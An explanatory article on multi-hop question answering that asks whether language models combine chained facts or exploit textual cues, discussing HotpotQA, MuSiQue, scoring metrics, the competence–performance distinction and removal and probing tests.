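# Do large language models reason over chained facts or exploit textual cues? Competence and performance in multi-hop evaluation

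## What a multi-hop question is and how a model can answer one without reasoning

A multi-hop question is meant to be answered by combining two or more separate facts, often from different documents. Each step toward the answer is called a hop. Researchers use these questions to test whether a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text, can combine facts as well as look them up. The test has long had a weakness, because a model can often find the right answer from a cue in the wording, without combining any facts, and get the same score.

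HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia, includes a question about which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first hop is to identify the actress, Shirley Temple. The second hop is to find out what office she held. Temple became Chief of Protocol of the United States, and the dataset lists "Chief of Protocol" as the answer.

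The head entity of a multi-hop question is what the question names, here the role of Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The bridge entity is the unnamed item that links the two facts, here Shirley Temple. The answer entity is what the question asks for, here Chief of Protocol. A sub-question is a single-hop question about one of these facts, such as "Who played Corliss Archer?"

Researchers count hops in different ways. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) treats a hop as a reasoning step that depends on the output of earlier steps, while *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate contexts a reader must move between. The Temple question has two hops by either definition.

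### The datasets

For *HotpotQA* (2018), Yang, Qi and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. In most pairs, the first article linked to the second, which supplied a bridge entity. The other pairs were for comparison questions, such as whether the bands Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country, which need two facts but no bridge. The dataset has 112,779 questions. In a sample of 100 from the development and test sets, Yang and colleagues judged that 42 needed a chain like the Temple one and about 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs. Later tests found that models can answer a far larger share without joining facts.

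Most of the relevant studies use HotpotQA's distractor setting, in which the model receives a question and ten paragraphs in random order. Two are gold paragraphs, which contain the facts needed for the answer. The other eight are distractors, retrieved from Wikipedia using the question as the search query. The search ranks paragraphs by the words and word pairs they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words and pairs. The distractors are therefore similar to the question by design, but nobody wrote them to support a particular wrong answer.

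The Temple question is an example, and *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) reprints all ten of its paragraphs. The gold ones are the entries for Temple and for *Kiss and Tell*. Five of the distractors concern Corliss Archer on radio, on television and in a film sequel, or people who worked on those programmes. These include Janet Waldo, who voiced Corliss Archer on the radio, and a film editor who cut episodes of the television series. Three more describe government positions that have nothing to do with Temple: Lord High Treasurer, Secretary of State for Constitutional Affairs, and the village accountant of the Indian subcontinent. A careless reader could take Waldo for the bridge, but no paragraph gives her a government post, so the reader would have a reason to reconsider.

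Two other datasets that come up often are 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates and logical rules (for example, the father of someone's father is their paternal grandfather). They used linked facts from the database Wikidata and ten Wikipedia paragraphs per question. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues chained existing single-hop questions into questions of two to four hops, and kept a link only if a trained model failed the later question with the earlier answer blanked out. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, according to *ConRAG* (2026).

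### Four ways round the reasoning

A shortcut is a way to the right answer that skips at least one intended hop. The simplest is word overlap, in which the model picks the sentence that most resembles the question and takes the answer from there. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) gives an example from HotpotQA. The question asks in which city a hotel company linked to the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group to Delhi. But the sentence with Delhi in it also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find the answer without working out how the family and the company are connected.

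This trick fails on the Temple question because the sentence that best matches the question, the one about *Kiss and Tell*, mentions no office. A model that matched the phrase "government position" would do even worse, because the paragraph on the Lord High Treasurer contains that phrase twice. Word overlap would work only if Temple's own entry mentioned Corliss Archer next to her diplomatic career, and the supplied version does not.

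A model gets further by matching the type of answer. The question asks for a government position, so the model looks for one and ignores everything else. Durrett makes this point with the Temple question in *Question Answering 2*, a university lecture, where Chief of Protocol is the only government position in the shortened context on the slides. The full ten paragraphs are harder, since they contain the three unrelated offices and also Temple's posts as ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia. But only one paragraph describes a woman who held any office, so a model that looks for a woman's government position can narrow the options to Temple's three posts without using *Kiss and Tell*. The same cue works for dates. Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) point out in *MoreHopQA* that if the supporting paragraphs contain a single date, a model asked for a date will probably guess right.

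A model can also rely on one paragraph and ignore the other. Temple's entry doesn't connect her with Corliss Archer, but it describes an actress who held office, so a model that saw only this entry could still match her to the woman in the question. It would be answering the second hop without the first. Trivedi and colleagues found the same flaw in a HotpotQA question about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader doesn't need to know that the author is Kurt Vonnegut, because the supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel. This shortcut and type matching often occur together. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) describe a model that was asked for the county of a man's birthplace and given only a paragraph about a city in Hancock County. It correctly answered "Hancock County" but could not say where the man was born.

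The last shortcut needs no paragraphs. The Temple question has been public since 2018, and its answer appears beside it on web pages such as Durrett's slides and LlamaIndex's *HotpotQADistractor Demo* documentation. A model trained on such a page could repeat the answer. Yun and colleagues report that a model given no supporting text correctly answered "Mike Medavoy" when asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. It is hard to know whether the model had stored the answer whole or recalled the distributor and then the founder, which would be two real hops from memory.

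Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, describe a borderline case, a second route through the Temple paragraphs. The entry for *A Kiss for Corliss* describes it as a sequel to *Kiss and Tell* with Temple in the starring role, so a reader might infer that she played Corliss in the first film as well. Chen and colleagues accept this as a valid chain, though a less well supported one. It joins facts but also relies on a guess about casting, and a test that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish it from the intended route.

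Trivedi and colleagues use simple arithmetic to explain why a model would prefer a shortcut. Let *p* be the probability that a model gets any one hop right, and assume that the hops are independent. A model that reasons through all *k* hops then answers correctly with probability at most *p*^*k*. Let *r* be the probability of getting the last hop right without the earlier answers, which doesn't depend on the length of the chain. If *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, reasoning through every hop is more accurate than the shortcut on two hops (0.64 against 0.5), barely more accurate on three (0.51), and less accurate on four (0.41). A good dataset therefore has to push *r* below *p*^*k*, which is the purpose of the filtering in MuSiQue.

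### Two settings and two kinds of model

The Temple question can test two different things. In the supplied-text setting, the model gets the paragraphs and has to find and join the facts there. In the recall setting, it gets only the question and has to use parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training. Answering from memory bypasses the test in the supplied-text setting but is necessary in the recall setting. The shortcut in the recall setting is to recall the final answer, or guess it by association, without going through the bridge. Word overlap with a paragraph can help only in the supplied-text setting.

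Researchers who supply the text have ways to prevent models from answering from memory. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) discarded every question that their models could answer with at least one gold paragraph missing.

In the recall setting, a model may connect the facts properly but have one of them wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) includes a reply to the Temple question in which the model splits it into the two sub-questions, answers the first with "Shirley Temple" and the second with "Chief of Staff", and gives the latter as its final answer. The steps are right, but the second fact is wrong. Written intermediate reasoning of this kind is called a chain of thought, and it makes the error easy to locate. From the final answer alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had a fact wrong or had failed to connect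 two correct ones.

The other distinction is how the model is prepared for the task. Researchers in the older studies mostly fine-tuned their models, training them on the dataset's own questions (about 90,000 in HotpotQA's case) and then testing them on others from the same collection. General language models such as GPT-4 usually receive only a prompt, with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, and their weights don't change.

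This matters because fine-tuning teaches a model the patterns of a dataset along with the task. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, cite another reading benchmark in which "2" is the correct answer to most questions that begin with "How many". A fine-tuned model will learn this pattern and score well by using it. A model that has never trained on the benchmark should not have learned it, which is a fair reason to expect better of prompted models, though not a conclusive one. Bhuiya and colleagues note that benchmark questions leak into training data, and a model will also learn some cues from any large body of text, such as that a question about a government position calls for a government position as its answer.

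### How the answers are scored

Most results on these datasets use two scores, exact match and F1, which Yang and colleagues took from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading test. Exact match is the percentage of replies identical to the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before computing either score, HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, lowercases the text and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

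Suppose the stored answer is "Chief of Protocol" and a model replies "she was Chief of Protocol". Three of the reply's five words are in the stored answer, so precision (the share of the reply that matches) is 3/5. The reply contains all three words of the stored answer, so recall (the share of the answer that the reply covers) is 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum: 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75. Exact match is zero. The reply is correct, but its F1 score is a quarter below full credit because the extra words "she was" lower precision.

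For the same question, a model's written reasoning in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the wrong answer "Secretary of State."

| Reply | Is it true of Temple? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of Protocol | yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| she was Chief of Protocol | yes | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |
| Chief of Protocol of the United States | yes | 3/6 | 3/3 | 0.67 |
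| Chief of Staff | no | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Secretary of State | no | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| ambassador to Ghana | yes | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0.00 |

A false answer scores the same as the full official title, and another correct answer scores zero. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but the bias against wordy answers remains. The early fine-tuned systems were seldom wordy because they copied a stretch of text from a paragraph, whereas a prompted model writes freely and tends to answer in sentences. Bhuiya and colleagues included worked examples in their prompts partly to keep the models to the expected format.

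Exact match is stricter than F1. In tests by Yun and colleagues, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.5 in F1 on HotpotQA but only 66.3 in exact match. Human answers on SQuAD scored 86.8 in F1 and 77.0 in exact match, losing points mostly because people included or left out inessential words. Neither score measures how a model reached its answer.

Researchers largely agree that these datasets leave room for shortcuts, but they disagree about how much prompted models depend on them. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that such models do avoid joining facts, using subtler cues than the word matching that earlier models used. Meng and colleagues conclude that the models they studied do reason across both documents, though not by solving the sub-questions one after the other.

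## Competence, performance and the argument for testing edge cases

Part of this disagreement concerns what a score can show about an ability. A model may answer correctly by using a shortcut, or it may be able to join facts but answer wrongly for some other reason. Linguists and psychologists face the same problem when they study people, so they separate competence, roughly what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Bhuiya and colleagues use this distinction to explain why they test models on unusual cases. Their argument is complicated by the fact that linguists first drew the distinction to excuse some of the errors that such tests provoke.

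### The distinction in linguistics and psychology

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in actual situations. In his view, a grammar describes the competence of an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by "memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest" and errors in applying that knowledge. Chomsky called such conditions "grammatically irrelevant". They affect what people say, but a grammar of English doesn't need rules for them.

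Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and sentences that change direction halfway through. Linguists and children learning the language both have to infer from it the rules that the speaker knows. Asking the speaker is unreliable because people can be wrong about the rules they follow.

Psychologists use the distinction to compare different kinds of mind. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence about how "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". Firestone attributes this to limited working memory, because the speaker understands how each clause works but can't hold them all in mind at once. An English speaker who fails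 to understand Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

Careful experiments can distinguish the two kinds of failure. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity. But they look longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as though it surprised them. They seem to know something about gravity, and poor control of their hands may explain the dropped toys. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

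Firestone calls comparisons of this kind "species-fair" and recommends them for machines, mainly with image classifiers in mind. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

These definitions rely on the idea of knowledge, and some readers will object to the claim that a language model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without relying on that idea. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Under these definitions, a shortcut that always worked would count as competence if the standard for a multi-hop question were simply the right answer. Researchers who study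 multi-hop reasoning want a stricter standard, in which the answer must also depend on every fact in the chain.

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the gap between competence and performance with two students. One cheats in an exam and gets a good mark without understanding the subject, while the other understands it but is so nervous that she fails. A model resembles the cheat if it picks "Chief of Protocol" only because Shirley Temple is the one woman in the ten paragraphs with a government post. It resembles the nervous student if it works out the answer properly but scores zero on exact match because it replies in a full sentence.

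According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to the models' successes. They readily ask whether a model succeeded by using a trick, but are slow to consider whether some obstacle made it fail. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid exaggerating what models can do, but still regard the result as a bias.

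### The edge-case argument

Bhuiya and colleagues make their case in a few lines. If researchers credit models with multi-hop reasoning, they should expect to see it in edge cases as well as in most cases, as they would with people. Bhuiya and colleagues describe this as looking at competence rather than performance, and they cite Chomsky. Combined with the design of their test, it amounts to the following argument:

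1. To say that a model can do multi-hop reasoning is to say that it has a general procedure for joining facts.
2. A general procedure also works on unusual questions.
3. Ordinary questions can't distinguish the procedure from a shortcut, because both lead to the right answer.
4. A plausible wrong path can distinguish them, because the shortcut leads to a wrong answer and the procedure still leads to the right one.
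5. So failure in the presence of a plausible wrong path counts against competence.

Suppose someone adds two invented paragraphs to the ten supplied with the Temple question. One describes an actress who played Corliss Archer in a stage version of *Kiss and Tell*, and the other says she later became Deputy Secretary of Labor. These are plausible distractors because they nearly fit the question and support a wrong answer, but fail on one detail, since the question asks about the film. A model that joins the right facts still gets from the film to Temple to Chief of Protocol, but a model that looks for a woman with a government post now has two candidates and no way to choose between them.

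The claim about a general procedure is the least controversial part. Millière and Rathkopf make the same point about addition. A model that had stored a table of sums would not be competent at addition, since it couldn't handle a sum missing from the table. But there are possibilities between a table and an algorithm. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes research by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover a narrow pattern of numbers. Enough of these rules would get most sums right and still fail in unexpected cases. If models join facts in a similar way, they may succeed on some kinds of question and not others, and a simple yes or no about competence would be misleading.

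The claim that a general procedure works on unusual questions is right as far as it goes. Van Duijn and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a model that reliably followed the rule should not show a gap of that size. (Newer reasoning models do much better, but likely sentences still help them.)

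A system that has a general procedure can still fail when something interferes with it. People stumble over Firestone's sentence about the dog, an edge case of English grammar, even though they know the grammar of relative clauses. A failure on an edge case therefore counts against competence only to the extent that researchers can rule out obstacles like limited memory.

There is good evidence that a model can answer ordinary questions well by using a shortcut. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, so it seemed to have learned the street map. When the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, its accuracy collapsed. The map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. The model probably never needed a coherent map to predict sensible taxi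 routes, because they cover only a small part of what can happen in a city.

But an ordinary question is uninformative only if it has a shortcut. MuSiQue uses filters meant to remove such questions. Researchers can also learn something by deleting a paragraph or asking the sub-questions separately, so plausible distractors are one of several methods.

A wrong path can expose a model's shortcut only if the shortcut leads down that path. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal added paragraphs to HotpotQA that misled the fine-tuned models of the time. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that nothing linked those paragraphs to the rest of the text, such as a name that appears in both. A model that uses subtler cues than word matching could ignore them, and the prompted models that Bhuiya and colleagues tested did.

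A badly made path can also mislead a good reader. If the invented paragraph said only that the actress played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, without mentioning the stage, the Temple question would have two defensible answers, and a model that chose the one from the invented paragraph would not have made a mistake.

### Lapses of attention

Chomsky's distinction may not support the conclusion at all. A reader who confuses the stage actress with the film actress has overlooked one word. That looks like a lapse of attention, and Chomsky listed distractions and shifts of attention among the things that have no bearing on competence. Bhuiya and colleagues cite Chomsky in support of their test, but they say it requires a model to pay close attention to small but important details, and it penalises what looks like the kind of error he wanted to set aside.

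People make such errors too. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, asks whether it is fair to dismiss human mistakes as mere performance errors while treating a model's mistakes as evidence about its competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", or scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers have thought critically a lot about how machines perform but very little about how to select and score the human comparison.

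Millière sees two consistent ways to treat human and model errors. If obstacles keep models from showing their competence, researchers can give less weight to some model errors, as they already do for people. Or, if human performance reflects human competence fairly closely, as many linguists outside Chomsky's tradition believe, researchers should count human errors too, provided they test people and models under matched conditions.

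Bhuiya and colleagues tested people on the same paragraphs, including the plausible distractors, and report that participants had no difficulty finding the right answer. Human error is therefore a weaker excuse for models' failures here than for their failures on deeply nested sentences, which people do find hard.

### Obstacles that hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for something that lowers performance but is not part of the capacity being tested, and "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the capacity is missing. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models: extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms.

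Their example of an extra demand is a dispute about nested grammar. In the sentence "The keys that the man beside the doors holds are rusty", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys", with seven words in between. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models difficult sentences of this kind and found that people did better.

Lampinen (2023) objected that people and models had not taken the same test. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no explanation of the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human tests. On this account, the models could already handle nested agreement but had difficulty working out what the task was.

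Models can learn from examples in a prompt, so the examples may have taught them how to do the task as well as explaining it. But the training that the people received may have done the same. Bhuiya and colleagues included worked examples in their prompts for multi-hop questions, so their models did not face the kind of test without examples that Lampinen criticised.

Separating the extra demand from the ability isn't always this easy. Millière and Rathkopf also discuss a debate about analogies between strings of letters, such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models could match or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled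 version requires counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which language models do badly without tools.

This has the same form as the edge-case argument about multi-hop questions. One side thinks the unusual version is a stricter test of the same ability, and the other thinks it tests an additional one. Millière and Rathkopf suggest deciding between them by looking at what causes the failure. The failure counts against competence if its cause lies in the parts of the system that also explain the system's successes, and is the result of an auxiliary factor if the cause lies in other parts.

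A standard language model can do only so much processing before it produces the next word, so a model that has to answer at once can do less processing than one that writes out its steps first. Geiping and colleagues (2025) showed a similar effect without written steps, using a model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose. One test sentence is about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, but after more repetitions it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the amount of processing had changed, so the early mistake was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

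The most awkward possibility for the edge-case argument is that mechanisms interfere with one another. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a network trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised its training examples and then developed a general method. For a while after the general method was in place, the memorised answers still spoiled the network's results on new sums. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that a fully trained network can also contain several methods for the same task, which may interfere with one another.

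A language model could likewise contain one mechanism that joins facts and another that matches types of answer. Plausible distractors might trigger the second so strongly that it overrides the first. The model would then get the question wrong even though it can join facts.

Such a failure means different things depending on how the model answers ordinary questions. If it normally joins facts, the matching mechanism is an outside disturbance, and the model resembles the nervous student. If it normally matches types, the distractors have exposed its usual method, and the model resembles the cheat. Because the score is the same in both cases, Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to identify an auxiliary factor is to look inside the model.

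### Whether resisting distraction is part of reading

A defender of the test can reply that reading well includes noticing details. Bhuiya and colleagues give practical reasons to care whether large language models are "attentive readers", the phrase in their paper's subtitle. A model that summarises a debate will meet plausible arguments on both sides, and a model that judges other models' output may have to compare nearly identical texts. A model that is easily misled is unsuitable for such work, whatever the reason.

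Chomsky's wording allows this reply. He called distractions irrelevant to grammar, but they may still be relevant to reading comprehension. A ringing phone has nothing to do with the content of a text, so a person who loses track because of it hasn't shown poor comprehension. But the word "film" in the Temple question is part of what the reader has to understand, so someone who overlooks it has answered a different question.

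This is a good defence of the test as a measure of whether a model can answer multi-hop questions reliably from messy documents, but a weaker defence of the claim that models avoid joining facts. A model that answers "Deputy Secretary of Labor" may have gone from Corliss Archer to the stage actress and then to the actress's office. If so, it joined two facts through a bridge entity, but they were the wrong two. It may instead have picked a government post at random. Only the random pick is a shortcut, and we can't tell from the wrong answer alone which of these happened.

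### Why a pass proves little

Gardner and colleagues proposed a related method, the contrast set, in 2020. A researcher slightly alters a test question, usually in a way that changes the right answer. With the invented paragraphs in place, changing "film" to "play" in the Temple question would change the answer from Chief of Protocol to Deputy Secretary of Labor. A model that gives the same answer to both versions has not properly used the word that differs between them. With plausible distractors, the researcher instead changes the paragraphs while keeping the right answer the same.

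Failing on such a pair shows that a model has a weakness, but passing shows less, because the researcher has tried only a few of the possible changes. Bhuiya and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Gardner and colleagues, say that the older tests of multi-hop reasoning have only "negative predictive power". If a model's score doesn't fall, the model may be reasoning well, or the researchers may have missed the changes that would make it fail.

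Suppose a researcher thinks an answer is equally likely to have come from a model that joins facts or one that uses a shortcut. If the answer is wrong, the odds that it came from the shortcut model are that model's error rate divided by the joining model's error rate. If it is right, the odds that it came from the joining model are that model's success rate divided by the shortcut model's success rate. The error rates in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

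| Type of test | Joining model's errors | Shortcut model's errors | Odds after a wrong answer | Odds after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong path catches the shortcut | 10% | 60% | 6 to 1 for the shortcut | 2.25 to 1 for joining |
| The same path, with an obstacle that hinders joining | 40% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for the shortcut | 1.5 to 1 for joining |
| The wrong path misses the shortcut | 10% | 10% | even | even |

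With a well-made path, a wrong answer is more informative than a right one. An auxiliary factor removes most of that advantage because it makes the joining model fail often too. If the path misses the shortcut, neither answer is informative, even when the test is repeated with thousands of questions. The joining model's error rate matters most, but nobody can observe it directly. Testing people gives a rough estimate, provided that people and models find the same things hard.

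Researchers also have to be careful about how far they generalize from a failure. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman warned against overstating the limits of language technology. People can easily turn a finding about one system into a claim about language models in general, and may keep repeating it after better systems arrive. Bhuiya and colleagues cite Bowman to explain why they retested large language models instead of relying on results from earlier fine-tuned ones. The same caution applies to their own results, since the strongest model they tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

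### Where to look for competence

Researchers who have tried to measure competence more directly disagree about where to find it. The linguist Roni Katzir (2023) argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because its weights and input fix the probabilities it gives to the next word. On this view, extra time wouldn't help a model as it helps a person who has misread a sentence. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that models correct some of their errors when they have room to write out their reasoning.

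Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to text, and that its replies to prompts are performance. For example, a researcher can check directly whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also put the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The prompt is a more demanding test because the model has to report on its own grammar as well as use it.

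Hu and Levy compared the two methods in four experiments on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, and prompted answers agreed with it less as the task and prompt moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure on a prompt of this kind can't prove that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge.

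For the Temple question, a researcher could compare the probabilities a model gives to "Chief of Protocol" and "Lord High Treasurer" as answers. This would be fairer to a model that struggles with the answer format. It wouldn't rule out shortcuts, because a model that only matches a woman to a government post would also give "Chief of Protocol" the higher probability. Companies also don't always let outsiders see these probabilities. OpenAI removed some of this access for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

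He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, argue that even these probabilities are an imperfect measure of competence, because they reflect statistical patterns in text as well as knowledge of the language. They therefore look for competence in the network's internal activity. They recorded the activity for each sentence in pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the good sentences from the bad ones.

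A probe can score well by learning quirks of the test sentences, so He and colleagues corrected for this by training the same kind of probe on random numbers in place of the model's activity. If *P* is the real probe's score and *R* is the score with random numbers, the corrected score is 2*P*(1 − *R*). When *R* is 0.5, which is chance, the corrected score equals *P*. When *P* is 0.9 and *R* is 0.6, the corrected score is 0.72.

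The probes scored 97% on syntax. When He and colleagues asked the models which of two sentences was better, the models scored 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Training the models to follow instructions improved their prompted answers about grammar but made little difference to the probes' scores.

The comparison between 97% and 56.1% is uneven because the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models had none. Lampinen criticised much the same mismatch in the tests of nested grammar. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that a model may not use the information that a probe finds. A probe might detect "Shirley Temple" in a model's activity even though the model chose its answer by type.

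Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, address this problem by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its answer changes. They count a model as competent at a task if it relies on the properties that determine the right answer and ignores those that tend to accompany it. In English, for example, the number of the subject determines whether the verb should be "cross" or "crosses", and a descriptive phrase after the subject makes no difference. Altering a competent model's internal record of the subject's number should therefore change the verb, but altering its record of the descriptive phrase should not. They score competence from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answers after such changes match those the task's structure predicts.

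Davies and colleagues tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards, using 14 tasks about how words are related, such as that a laser is a kind of device. The method would suit multi-hop questions well. If a researcher replaced a model's internal record of Shirley Temple with one of Janet Waldo, who has no government post in the paragraphs, and the model still answered "Chief of Protocol", its answer would not have depended on the bridge. However, it is difficult to change one property inside a network without damaging others.

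Millière and Rathkopf care more about how general the model's procedure is than about where the evidence comes from, so they rule out the giant table of sums. They warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it reaches its answers differently from people. For example, a model that adds reliably is competent at addition even if no human uses its method.

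A model could work through the Temple question backwards, by finding every woman in the paragraphs who held office and checking whether any of them played Corliss Archer in the film. Few people would read that way, but the method uses both facts and would still work if the invented stage actress were added. A model that skipped the check would give the same answer to the original question, but would have no way to rule out a wrong answer from the invented paragraphs. Meng and colleagues report that models connect two documents without solving the sub-questions in order, but this does not show that the models lack competence, because they may have another method that is just as general.

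To find out how general a method is, researchers have to try it on unusual questions or work out how it operates inside the network. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend doing both. They would give a model a high degree of credit for an ability if its answers hold up when the test changes, its internal activity contains the relevant information, and interventions show that the information affects its answers. Evidence from interventions is still scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights, which mostly limits outside researchers to small models and narrow tasks.

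## Tests that remove information or ask the sub-questions separately

Researchers without access to a model's weights can learn how it reaches its answers by changing what they supply or what they ask. In a removal test, they take away a fact that the question is supposed to require. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need that hop. In a sub-question test, they ask the whole question and then each of its parts. A model that gets the whole question right but fails a part probably reached its answer another way. Both designs produced strong evidence of shortcuts in fine-tuned models, but their results are harder to interpret when a model has memorized much of Wikipedia.

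### Removing a paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. The model, a version of the early language model BERT, read the question with each of HotpotQA's ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. It reached 67.1 F1, while the best multi-hop system on the public leaderboard at the time had 69.8.

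Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, so the Temple question became "What government position was held". The model still scored 52.1. It did badly only on comparison questions that really need two facts, such as which of two authors was born first, where it scored close to chance.

Min and colleagues read 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35, including the Temple question, could be answered from one because the distractors were weak. A further 26 contained more detail than a reader needed. Eight did not involve two steps, and the other four had faulty answers.

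People can also answer many of these questions without all the evidence. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 on the same questions without one of the gold paragraphs. This isn't evidence that the second group couldn't join two facts. A score that stays high when evidence is removed shows that the questions didn't require joining facts, but it is weaker evidence of whether the reader can join them.

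A model built to read one paragraph at a time also doesn't show what other models do. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a removal test for any model that gives a confidence score with its answer. They run the model once without the first gold paragraph and once without the second, and keep the answer with the higher confidence score. If that answer is right, the model could have answered the question without connecting the two facts. They call this disconnected reasoning, and a question counts as a case of it only to the extent that the model also answers the original version correctly.

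With the *Kiss and Tell* entry missing, a model can still find "Chief of Protocol" in Temple's entry. With Temple's entry missing, it might answer "Lord High Treasurer", presumably with less confidence. "Chief of Protocol" therefore becomes the final answer, although the model never saw both facts in the same run. There are 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways to split *n* supporting facts into two groups, so a question with four facts has seven splits. The model needs to succeed on only one of them.

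XLNet, a strong model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By this test, it could have earned 54.4 of those points through disconnected reasoning, leaving 17.5 for connecting facts. An older, much simpler network had about the same remainder, so most of the apparent progress from that network to XLNet was in disconnected reasoning. To check the test, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same on the removal test as it did ordinarily.

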